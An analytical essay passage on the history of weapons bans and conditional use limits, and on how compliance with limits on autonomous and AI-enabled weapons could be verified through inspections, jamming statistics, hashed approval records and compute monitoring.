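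Nine of 12 bans on use succeeded, and all nine left states free to own the weapon. Bans on possession did slightly better, with seven of eight succeeding, but that difference disappears if the Biological Weapons Convention is not counted as a success. Scharre and Lamberth rate the convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", one of which was the secret Soviet programme. Hardly anyone has used biological weapons since, but the convention was supposed to stop states from having them.

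### Useful weapons got weaker rules

The larger problem is that the type of rule varied with how much armed forces needed the weapon. Governments put conditional limits on submarines, bombers, landmines and incendiaries, which armed forces relied on, and complete use bans on things like poison and glass fragments, which they could mostly do without. Crootof (2015), a legal scholar, quotes a writer who concluded in 1928 that "a weapon will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". The Hague conferences had banned expanding bullets but not high explosive shells or torpedoes.

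A government that won't give up a weapon may still agree to limit some uses of it, so conditional limits tend to be applied to the weapons that are hardest to control. These limits might have failed because they were conditional, or because the weapons were too useful for any rule to hold. Scharre and Lamberth lean towards the first explanation and think complete bans on submarines and military aircraft might have succeeded. But governments discussed abolishing submarines and never did, and if they had, Germany might well have built some anyway before 1939.

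The list omits most proposed bans that were never adopted. Crootof's definition of success is stricter. It requires a ban to be both enacted and effective at limiting use, so a proposal that fails in negotiation counts as a failure. Complete bans would look worse by that standard, since many failed in negotiation because the weapons were useful.

Comparing different rules on the same weapon avoids some of this. The 1980 conditional rules on landmines failed, while Scharre and Lamberth rate the complete 1997 ban as generally successful. But the two sets of rules did not bind the same countries, and countries that wanted to keep their mines could stay out of the ban.

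Some evidence suggests that the ban also influenced countries outside it. According to *Do weapons prohibitions work?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, 41 of the more than 50 countries that once made landmines had stopped. The United States, which never joined the ban, decided in 2014 to stop using landmines outside the Korean peninsula. By the article's own account, it is hard to prove that the treaty caused such changes. Its figures also date from about 2018, before Finland, Lithuania and Poland made plans to start production.

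Lewis, in a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, draws the opposite lesson from landmines. Lewis argues that the conditional rules states tightened in 1996 are the better model for autonomous weapons, because the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban. All three have joined the 1996 rules and stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty. Scharre and Lamberth's list has no separate entry for those rules, so it doesn't assess the strongest candidate for a conditional limit that worked.

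The history of gas weapons also weakens the case for complete bans. States broke the 1899 ban on use but largely kept the 1925 one, at least on the battlefields of the Second World War. The 1925 ban closed the loophole for gas released from cylinders, which may have helped, but by then armies had also fought a gas war and knew what retaliation was like.

The entries also aren't independent of one another, so the nine successful use bans are weaker evidence than nine separate tests would be. Three of the nine concern poison or gas, and the 1899 rule on expanding bullets built on the 1868 rule on exploding ones. Scharre and Lamberth argue that successful bans make later ones easier, because people already regard a similar weapon as shameful.

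They also relied on their own judgment of the outcomes, and their coding stops in 2022. Since then, the last treaty capping American and Russian nuclear launchers has expired, and states have started to leave the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* treats the moves to leave the mine ban as proof that a weapon's usefulness can outweigh humanitarian concerns. Someone coding the list today would probably give two or three capability limits lower ratings.

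Nobody seems to have built a larger dataset that sorts rules by their design. Morrow's study of the laws of war comes closest, but it scored compliance by subject, such as gas or prisoners, and only in wartime. Its results therefore can't show whether taking a weapon away works better than restricting its use.

### What Watts and Crootof look for

The weapon may matter as much as the rule. Two legal scholars have used the historical record to compile lists of criteria for identifying weapons that states are willing to restrict.

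Sean Watts asks whether a weapon will tolerate regulation of any kind. Scharre and Lamberth summarise the six criteria:

- *Effectiveness*: states resist limits on a weapon that lets them reach targets they could not reach before, or that promises victory.
- *Novelty*: the record is mixed, since states have tried to regulate some new weapons and refused to regulate others.
- *Deployment*: a weapon that armies already use widely is hard to restrict.
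- *Medical compatibility*: so is one whose wounds military hospitals know how to treat.
- *Disruptiveness*: powerful states often try to restrict weapons that threaten their position.
- *Notoriety*: public disgust makes restriction more likely.

Crootof asks only about bans, and lists eight traits. Four concern the weapon: a ban is likelier to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering, can't be aimed at soldiers alone, is ineffective, or has a substitute that does the same job. The other four are a clear and narrow rule, earlier regulation of something similar, public pressure, and enough commitment from states. (The last of these comes close to restating the result.)

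Both treat military value as the most important factor, but Crootof adds that narrow wording helps a ban survive because states know exactly what they are giving up. The Hague declaration of 1907 against dropping explosives from balloons also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", and Crootof suspects that fewer states ratified it because of this breadth. States were fairly willing to give up bombing from balloons, but much less so once they had aeroplanes.

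Neither list includes the choice between banning use and banning possession. Watts and Crootof may have thought this choice mattered less than the weapon's value, or they may not have looked for it. Either way, their work gives little support to the idea that one design is generally stronger than the other.

Crootof and Watts (2016) are both pessimistic about limits on autonomous weapons, for somewhat different reasons. Crootof finds that the weapons are already uniquely effective at some tasks, such as reacting faster than a person can, so states won't give them up. Watts, in *Autonomous weapons*, puts more weight on uncertainty. States don't yet know how effective the weapons will be, so they are reluctant to accept specific limits soon. Crootof's view has held up better, now that armies depend so heavily on drones. But only a few states supported a ban when Crootof wrote, and governments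 have since agreed to draft rules of some kind.

### The blinding-laser protocol

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, because governments adopted it before any army had used the weapon in war. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written from inside the ICRC's legal division, describes the nine years it took to reach agreement. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use laser weapons against people, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts, where opponents of a ban argued that it was better for a soldier to be blinded than killed.

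In spring 1995 a Chinese company, Norinco, offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair. Its sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the main applications. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign, because governments could no longer treat the problem as distant. The United States had been the only country to oppose a protocol openly at the last preparatory meeting. After a report from Human Rights Watch and a letter from 51 members of Congress, the Pentagon changed its policy on 1 September. States adopted the protocol six weeks later.

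The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat purpose or one of several. It protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Members may not transfer these weapons to anyone, and they must take all feasible precautions, including training, to avoid blinding people with other lasers. The protocol exempts blinding that is a side effect of legitimate military use.

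The ban on blinding laser weapons still allows armies to use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage enemy sensors. They may also use "dazzlers" that blind people temporarily, as American troops did in Iraq in 2006 against drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. The ban also appears not to cover lasers designed to kill, or those designed to blind only people looking through binoculars or a telescopic sight.

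Members may also make and store blinding lasers. A draft from January 1995 had the words "produce and" in square brackets, the usual sign that negotiators had not agreed on them, and the final text omits them. The protocol therefore completely bans the use of a narrow class of weapon and adds one part of a capability limit, a ban on transfer. Scharre and Lamberth code only the use ban. The transfer ban is useful because the ICRC expected these lasers to cost no more than an ordinary rifle and to spread quickly. A company like Norinco may still sell them to its own country's army, but it loses the export market.

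The protocol banning blinding lasers has worked so far. Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) calls it by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon and says the lasers have not been used in any armed conflict. Scharre and Lamberth are less sure about the exemption for blinding as a side effect. They suspect that deliberate blinding would soon follow if armies used lasers widely for other purposes and often blinded people by accident.

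A critique in Just Security, an online law journal, objects to any ban on a particular technology. The ICRC had argued that nothing could restore a blinded soldier's sight, and the critique replies that treatment is improving quickly. Medical progress could even narrow the ban on blinding lasers, since a state might argue that a laser injury is no longer permanent if doctors can repair it.

### Is it a precedent for autonomous weapons?

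Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 paper for CCW delegates, argues that the 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a model for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Governments had the same worries in both cases: cheap weapons reaching repressive governments and armed groups, doubt about what existing law required, and harm to useful technology. In 1995, Japan, the United States and others insisted on keeping their lasers for targeting and range-finding, and kept them. Human Rights Watch expects that a ban on fully autonomous weapons could likewise leave remotely controlled drones and self-driving cars unrestricted.

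Crootof disagrees, and compares the two weapons on the traits that helped earlier bans. The main differences are these.

| Trait that helps a ban | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A substitute exists | Yes, dazzlers | Not where speed or survival rules out a person |
| Armies do not yet depend on the weapon | Yes | No, several types are in service |
| States know what they are giving up | Yes, the effects are predictable | No, there is no agreed definition |
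| The weapon causes needless injury | Yes | Not necessarily |

Human Rights Watch concedes that autonomous weapons might transform war in a way that blinding lasers would not have, and concludes that this makes a ban more urgent. Crootof answers that Human Rights Watch ignores how this difference affects states' willingness to give up the weapons. Crootof is right about the politics, because the same capabilities that lead critics to see a weapon as revolutionary also make armies want it.

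One argument from the laser talks does carry over to drones. Experts told the ICRC in 1991 that rich countries' lead in blinding lasers would last 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. Cheap drones have also spread quickly, so a large military power might reason the same way about them, unless it was already fighting a war in which it needed them.

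Human Rights Watch also wants to ban development, which the laser protocol doesn't do. A rule that copied the protocol closely would forbid states to use or transfer weapons specifically designed to select and attack people without an operator's approval. It would let states build such weapons, and it wouldn't cover deaths from an autonomous weapon's attack on a tank. Crootof warns that states won't sign a ban if its definition of autonomous weapons includes ones their armies now rely on, and that a ban covering only machines that reason like people would restrict almost nothing.

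The words "specifically designed" were already hard to apply to lasers. The US Army's rifle-mounted laser could blind people, but its official purpose was to jam enemy sights, so its makers could have denied that it was a blinding weapon. The makers of a drone that can recognise both vehicles and people could more easily deny that it was designed to attack people, because its owner can change the setting that lists which targets it may attack.

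## What an outsider can observe of an AI-enabled weapon

States comply with some arms control agreements that have no system for checking compliance. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University reviewed 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, undetectable fragments and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. But armies lose little by giving up those weapons. An army that expects to need autonomous weapons will want some evidence that its rivals are complying too.

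Vaynman and Volpe advise limiting behaviour instead of capabilities. Their advice assumes that outsiders can see what a weapon does more easily than what its software could do. This assumption is true for some limits on use, but mostly false for the requirement for human control, which is central to the talks in Geneva.

### Four ways to check

Because software is hard to observe, Scharre and Lamberth suggest four approaches. States could inspect the software, restrict physical features that outsiders can see, regulate how the machines behave, or restrict the computing hardware.

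Inspectors who opened up a drone could see whether its program waits for an operator's approval before attacking, but not what other versions the owner has stored elsewhere. The owner could also load a different program as soon as they left. Inspectors would learn how the drone finds its targets, which would help their own army hide from it. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject such inspections as too intrusive.

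Modern targeting software is also hard to interpret. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare it with two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though the INF Treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and any trained expert could check the result. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable measurement for AI, because research into how neural networks work internally has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. Interpretability matters less for the approval step, which engineers can write as a few lines of ordinary code outside the neural network, but it is hard to know whether those lines will still be in place a week later.

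Inspectors could check a sample of drones instead of opening every one. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that checks on intangible technology usually rely on risk assessment and statistical spot checks instead of a full count. If, hypothetically, 5% of an army's drones carried forbidden software, inspectors who picked 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. But if the army could replace the software on the whole fleet by radio before the inspectors opened the first drone, they would find nothing, however many they checked. Scharre and Lamberth mention possible remedies, such as monitoring software continuously for changes or building a restriction into the hardware. They consider inspections a weak solution without such measures.

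Governments could avoid the software problem by restricting size, weight, endurance or payload. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments worried about swarms of small drones that target people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Inspectors would look for guns, bomb bays and mounting points under the wings. A state couldn't add these with a software update, so it would need time to build new hardware. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the best option for verification, but accepts that it is too late because about 40 countries already own armed drones. Such a ban would also work badly for the smallest drones, because a soldier can strap a grenade to a hobby drone in minutes.

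Two navies could write different programs and both comply with a rule on behaviour, such as the minimum distance for uncrewed ships. Scharre and Lamberth also suggest rules on how an armed autonomous system should signal that it is about to escalate. Observers can see whether a system follows such a rule, but they can't see what it will do after its next software update, so a year of compliance gives them no warning of a change.

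Restrictions on hardware could cover specialised AI chips or the large computing centres that train AI models. Because few companies can make the most advanced chips, governments have some control over who gets them. In 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American manufacturing equipment. But a drone needs only a small computer. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that the drone used an Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers.

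The table compares the four approaches. The times in the last column are rough estimates.

| What the rule covers | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden | How fast a state could reverse compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The program in the machines that inspectors open | Other copies and later versions | Minutes or hours |
| Physical features | Size, weapon mounts, payload | The software, which the rule ignores | Weeks to years, except for converted hobby drones |
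| Behaviour | What the machine does near an observer | Why it did so, and what it will do next | Minutes or hours |
| Computing hardware | Chip factories, legal sales, large data centres | Resold chips, and what any chip is computing | Months or years, or at once from a stockpile |

The two rules that an update can't undo both restrict capability, and they would also take the most away from armies and companies.

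### Which limits on use leave traces

Whether outsiders can check a limit on a weapon's use depends on what the limit requires. Some requirements concern physical events. Satellites can photograph a wreck or crater, and witnesses can confirm where it is. Radar can count the drones in an attack and measure how close an uncrewed ship came to another vessel. Wreckage and damage usually show what a weapon hit.

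A weapon may hit something other than its target, though. According to The Insider, the software in the Zaporizhzhia drone was meant to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building and exploded near the petrol station. An observer judging by the three deaths would conclude that the drone had broken a rule against targeting people, while its software suggests that its target was an object.

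A limit on place, number or distance is also much easier to check if it covers every drone of a given type, whether autonomous or piloted. Suppose a treaty banned only autonomous drones from cities. A wreck in a city centre would prove where the drone went, but investigators would also have to prove that it had been choosing its own targets. If the treaty banned all armed drones of that size from cities, the wreck alone would prove a violation. The INF Treaty's negotiators widened their ban for the same reason. Armies would probably resist, because they would also lose the use of piloted drones in cities.

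When a rule requires a person to approve each strike, the approval rarely leaves any trace outside the attacker's own systems. It is a click on a console, perhaps hundreds of kilometres from the target. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, asks how anyone could tell whether a weapon was operating autonomously at a given moment if autonomy comes down to "merely flipping a software switch".

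AI in nuclear command is even harder to check. A program that sorts warning data or advises a president on whether to launch leaves no wreckage and has no flight path, and Scharre and Lamberth expect that rivals could not observe whether a government was restricting it. The first visible evidence of a breach might be a missile launch. Fujimoto and Benz write that nobody has a way to verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, so even the government that owns the system may not know how it would behave. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons could still be worth making because each government has its own reasons to keep it, but rivals would have to trust that it was being kept.

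### What jamming can reveal

Outsiders can sometimes infer from a weapon's behaviour that nobody was controlling it. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) lists signs such as reactions too fast for a person and attacks by too many drones for operators to steer each one. Altmann would look for a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the attacker plausibly has operators for. These signs are not conclusive, because hundreds of drones can follow routes programmed in advance, which is autonomy in navigation but not in choosing targets. Drones that change course in response to events are stronger evidence.

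Attacks that continue under jamming are another clue, and an example with invented figures shows how much they prove. Suppose that 20% of an enemy's strikes are autonomous and the rest are piloted. Under jamming, 90% of the autonomous strikes continue, and so do 40% of the piloted ones, because some drones use fibre-optic cables and others carry on towards a target that an operator has already picked. In 100 jammed strikes, one would expect:

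| | Continue | Stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Piloted | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Of the 50 strikes that continue under jamming, 18 are autonomous, so the probability that such a strike was autonomous is 36%. It is still more likely that a person chose the target, although the 90% figure alone might suggest that the case was nearly proved. If only 2% of all strikes were autonomous, the probability would be about 4%.

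Other evidence can improve these odds. In the early 1990s, government experts studied 21 possible checks for the Biological Weapons Convention and found that some would work better in combination, according to Persi Paoli and colleagues. Suppose wreckage such as cable spools let investigators rule out 28 of the 32 piloted strikes that continued. Then 18 of the remaining 22 strikes, or 82%, would be autonomous.

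Weak evidence also affects whether a government is better off complying. If a government treats every strike that continues as a breach, it detects 90% of autonomous strikes but also raises a false alarm over 40% of piloted ones. In the reciprocity model, with the original payoffs, a discount factor of 0.9 and that false-alarm rate, complying is the better choice only if the chance of detection is at least 91%, so 90% is slightly too low. Without false alarms, 11% would be enough.

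A government would do much better to count strikes than to judge them one by one. Suppose it waits for 100 jammed strikes and declares a breach if 46 or more continue. An enemy whose strikes are all piloted would average 40, and would reach 46 by chance about 13% of the time. An enemy that let software choose the target in a fifth of its strikes would average 50, and would reach 46 about 82% of the time. That is well above the detection chance now needed in the model, which is only 37%. Waiting for 100 strikes delays any punishment and so makes it count for less, but complying would still be the better choice with a discount factor of 0.7.

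This method requires the government to know that 40% is normal for piloted drones, and that figure would change. If an army kept its promise but fitted fibre-optic cables to more of its drones, more of its strikes would continue under jamming, and it would start to look as if it were cheating.

### Disputed strikes in Libya and Ukraine

The best-known dispute began with a UN report of March 2021, which alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The wording is ambiguous, since a human operator can also engage someone remotely. According to Kallenborn, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. In this case the capability was fairly clear and the use was in dispute, the reverse of what supporters of use limits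 would hope for.

*Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian drone maker confirmed a battlefield test from about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news item, adds that the drones lost contact with their operator after entering the area, and that the destroyed equipment and dead soldiers were found afterwards. If so, even the people who launched the drones had to infer what they had done from what was left on the ground. The main evidence is the maker's word, and a company that sells drones has a commercial reason to say they work. If a treaty made such a test illegal, companies would be much less likely to talk about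 it.

Wreckage can be better evidence than either side's statements. Kallenborn argues that a drone with no means of receiving commands was very probably autonomous, and that a drone without a specialised AI chip very probably was not. The second claim seems too strong, because a landmine needs no chip at all, and Kallenborn mentions that hobbyists have built paintball guns that find and shoot their own targets.

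Many drones will also not fit clearly under either rule. Litnarovych (2025), in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone*, describes a drone whose wreck a Ukrainian electronics expert photographed in June 2025. It had a camera, an Nvidia processor and an artificial vision module, but also a radio modem that let operators steer it from up to 150 kilometres away. No one could tell from the hardware whether a person or the software had been choosing the target when the drone came down.

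The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026 is better documented. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported it for The New York Times. Investigators examined the wreckage of the drone, a Russian Molniya, and of others of the same type that had hit the city. According to Meduza (2026), one of their main reasons for thinking the drones were fully autonomous was that they carried video cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. An operator can still control a drone without an antenna through a fibre-optic cable, but the investigators also had the software. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the software was unencrypted and that its object-recognition code was still readable.

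This is probably the strongest public evidence that a drone chose its own target in an attack that killed people. All of it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in the conclusion, although an independent laboratory could examine the same parts. It also depended on Russia leaving the code readable. Kallenborn notes that sophisticated military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and any army that wanted to hide autonomous attacks would have good reason to do both.

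Even if everyone accepted the evidence, governments could disagree about whether the drone was an autonomous weapon. The Insider reports that operators directed it to that particular petrol station, and that the software chose a target only in the final stretch of the flight. Under the ICRC's definition the drone seems to qualify, since it selected what to hit after its last human instruction. Russia could argue that a person had already chosen the petrol station as the target, and that the software only guided the drone to a part of it. A treaty would have to specify how precisely a person must choose the target.

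### Sealed records of human control

If outsiders can't see an approval, the attacker could record it and prove later that the record is genuine. Gubrud and Altmann proposed this in 2013 for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small network of experts. Their method uses a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes even one bit of the file, the code no longer matches, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The proposal works roughly as follows:

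1. The console records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander, which each might carry in a physical key that the weapon needs to work.
2. When the operator orders an attack, the system takes the part of the recording that covers the choice of target and the order, and calculates its hash.
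3. A "glass box" on the console stores the hash and the exact time. The name refers to the box's design, which is open for everyone to examine.
4. A second glass box on the weapon records when it fires, and receives the hash from the console over the radio link.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes and check the boxes. The state keeps the recordings.
6. If someone questions an attack, the state hands over the recording, and the inspectors check that it produces the same hash.

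The inspectors would hold no military secrets in the meantime. Gubrud and Altmann write that if a spy stole the inspectors' database, it would contain "only strings of gibberish". In his 2024 version, Altmann adds that states would hand over recordings only when the recordings no longer mattered to the fighting, after some months but probably not much more than a year. Inspectors could investigate suspicious attacks or ones chosen at random.

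A matching hash would prove that nobody had altered the recording since the attack. The two time stamps would show that the order came before the shot, and the hash in the weapon's box would show that the weapon and the console were in contact. The recording might also show how carefully the operator had decided. For example, an operator who approved 30 targets in a minute could not easily claim to have judged each one.

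The hash can't prove that the recording was genuine. A state that staged a video and fed it to the console during an attack would get a valid hash of a fake. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and aim for evidence that is difficult to forge. Altmann lists cheating and countermeasures among the topics that still need systematic study. The records also cover only weapons that have the boxes. A state could keep a second, unregistered set of drones, and inspectors would learn of them only from wreckage or witnesses.

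The scheme suits large, reusable aircraft better than the drones that now do much of the fighting in Ukraine. Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons, and notes that armed forces already record remote attacks. But Kallenborn writes that Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones, and many destroy themselves when they hit. Inspectors could not visit them all. For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann suggests sending the data to the control station just before the attack. That requires a working radio link, so the record would be missing if the enemy jammed the signal, which is also when an army has most reason to let the drone choose its own target.

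The delay makes the records less useful for reciprocity, because a government deciding whether to retaliate this week can't wait a year for a recording. They would be more useful for clearing states that had kept their promise, since a falsely accused state could choose to hand over its recording early. A state that never produced recordings would look guilty, even though no single missing recording would prove anything. Altmann suggests that states could start before any treaty exists by depositing hashes with an intermediary they trust. This would test the technology and show which armies were willing to keep such records.

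### Monitoring chips and data centres

Much of the recent work on verifying AI agreements concerns the computers that train AI models, and most of it is about general AI development, not weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, so that each side had warning of what the other was doing. Both could carry on developing AI.

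Large training runs are fairly easy to notice because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Governments could require data centres to log how they use their chips, and future chips might produce cryptographic proof of how they were used without revealing training details. But large runs may become a worse guide to what AI can do, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, and some models gain abilities when they use more computing to work on a problem after training.

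To check a declaration, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. The answers could also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in weapons inspections, and Daley argues that AI makes it worse. Software that can find a hidden training run in a mass of data can also be used to work out a laboratory's schedule from reports that look harmless. A rival could store those reports and analyse them again years later with better software.

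In Daley's account, this creates a vicious circle. A state that fears spying hands over less data. Its rival becomes less sure that it is complying and demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. A better monitoring system can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. No AI agreement exists yet to test this. Daley accepts that well-designed cryptographic checks can limit what they themselves reveal. But the checks can't stop an intelligence agency from combining the results with satellite images, job advertisements and power bills.

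Daley's main proposal is to design monitoring so that the inspected state can verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. In six limited verification tasks, researchers have measured and reduced how much extra information leaks. Daley cautions that these results do not show that such methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

Even with better technology, governments would still have to decide how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed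 inspections. Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons could likewise disagree about whether evidence that is right 82% of the time is good enough.

It is uncertain how much of this would help with weapons. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) considers computing power the most promising ingredient of AI to monitor, ahead of data and algorithms, but notes that the same computers can run climate models or simulations for military planning. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting computing power for military AI alone. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to risk in military AI than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

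The hypothesis looks doubtful for drones. The program in the Zaporizhzhia drone was small enough to run on a minicomputer, and training a program to recognise propane tanks probably takes a tiny fraction of the computing that a leading general model needs. A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary businesses would miss that training. Monitoring data centres could reveal more about the large models that armed forces may use to analyse intelligence or plan operations, but it would not show whether an officer has to approve the strikes such a model recommends.

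## Which limits armed forces accept

Verifying compliance with a rule matters only if the states that own the weapon accept it. Governments sign treaties, but military officers advise them on what they can do without. In 1920 a League of Nations commission of officers rejected peacetime limits on gas, and in 1995 governments adopted the ban on blinding lasers only after the Pentagon had changed its policy.

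### Why a use limit asks less

Under a use limit, an army keeps its weapons, so it can still threaten to answer an attack in kind, and it can use them if a rival cheats or a war goes badly. American officials already reason like this about autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, reports that they have said the United States may be compelled to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

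Research can continue too, including research on defences. An army that wants to protect its tanks from drones that choose their own targets will need to test its defences by flying such drones at its own tanks. A ban on development would need an exception for these tests, and a rival would have trouble telling them from a breach.

A use limit also fits into routines that armies already have. Commanders give orders about what their troops may attack, and military lawyers check whether new weapons are legal. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to carry out such checks. Armies may find these reviews easy to accept partly because the reviews have restricted them so little. In 2016 Human Rights Watch knew of fewer than 30 states with a review process, and of no state that had stopped developing or producing a weapon because it failed a review.

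Just Security's *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Might be Smarter Than Banning Them* predicts that many states would find it "more palatable" to keep autonomous weapons out of cities than to give them up. It also suggests limiting which targets the weapons may engage, making them easy to recall, and controlling how they learn. It says the states that actually go to war are unlikely to sign a ban soon.

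### Dunlap's case for regulating effects

Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and military lawyer, thinks bans on particular weapons are often wrong in principle as well as hard to win support for. In Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, he argues that the law should regulate effects and let armies use any technology that complies with the core principles of humanitarian law. His reason is that a ban reflects the technology that exists when it is written and may later force a law-abiding army to use a worse weapon.

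Dunlap's main example is landmines. The Mine Ban Treaty was a response to mines that stay dangerous for decades, but it also bans antipersonnel mines that neutralise themselves after a set time. An air force that wants to close an enemy airfield could scatter self-neutralising mines over the runway, which would be usable again once the mines expired. An air force that has given up antipersonnel mines may have to break up the runway with high explosives, leaving it closed to relief flights after the war. Troops facing fighters in a cave could mine the entrance. Without mines, they might blow it shut with people inside, or use a thermobaric weapon, which sets fire to the air and uses up the oxygen.

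In its reservation to Protocol III of the CCW, the United States kept the right to use incendiary weapons in places with civilians if it judges that they would do less harm than the alternatives. Dunlap gives the example of a germ weapons factory, where intense heat could destroy the germs but high explosives might spread them.

Another of the examples is weaker. In 1991 American tanks fitted with ploughs buried Iraqi soldiers alive in their trenches, and Dunlap suggests that tear gas would have been more humane. It may have been, but the convention that bans tear gas in battle dates from 1993, so it can't be why the Americans didn't use it.

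Human Rights Watch replies that people can almost always imagine a lawful use for a widely condemned weapon. Defenders of cluster munitions used to describe an attack on a lone military target in an empty desert, but armies then used them in populated parts of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to spread beyond their safest uses in the same way, because commanders will be tempted during combat. Repressive governments and armed groups could also acquire the weapons and remove any limits in the software.

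Dunlap is mostly describing a careful army, and Human Rights Watch is mostly describing a careless one. Whether allowing a weapon saves lives depends largely on how many armies of each kind there are and which of them would obey a ban. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in every 100 attacks a careful army kills two fewer civilians with some weapon than with the alternative, while a careless army kills ten more. If every army would obey a ban, allowing the weapon would save lives only if careful armies made more than five-sixths of the attacks. If all careful armies but only one in five careless armies would obey, allowing the weapon would save lives if careful armies made more than half of the attacks.

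Dunlap expects careless users to ignore bans, and points out that improvised bombs have killed more than 2,500 Americans despite the treaty on mines. A possession ban can still affect careless users by shrinking the supply. Most of the countries that once made landmines had stopped by about 2018. That helps against factory-made weapons but not home-made bombs. Small autonomous drones may be more like home-made bombs, since the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia ran on a minicomputer available from resellers.

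### Judging a rule under fire

Limits on use may appeal more to defence ministries than to the officers who have to apply them. An officer about to launch an autonomous munition under a conditional limit has to judge, perhaps in minutes and with poor information, whether the search area is free of civilians and will stay that way. Just Security's article on regulation acknowledges that this judgement becomes less reliable the longer and farther the weapon flies. The officer is still answerable under international criminal law for the decision to launch.

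The same article argues that the law requires a commander to use an available autonomous weapon if doing so would reduce harm to civilians. On that view, a commander could be at fault for using the weapon or for not using it. A complete ban removes both risks. Human Rights Watch points out that a ban also makes violations easier to identify, because any use is a breach and nobody has to investigate whether each attack met the conditions.

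Soldiers may also resent being forbidden to use a weapon more than never having had it. A platoon under mortar fire might have a drone that could find the mortar by itself, but be under orders to keep that mode off because a village is nearby. If soldiers die while an operator searches for the mortar by hand, the survivors will have a specific rule to blame. German submarine captains in 1939 faced a similar choice between their orders and their own safety, and those orders lasted only weeks.

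But soldiers can also resent a ban on possession. Dunlap complains bitterly that it is wrong to deny young Americans in danger a lawful technology that would help them. Soldiers can miss a weapon they were never issued if they know the enemy has it. This argument for banning possession is therefore strongest before any army has the weapon, and that time has passed for many autonomous weapons.

### The American review process

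The United States sets out its own rules in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012. The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without other countries' consent.

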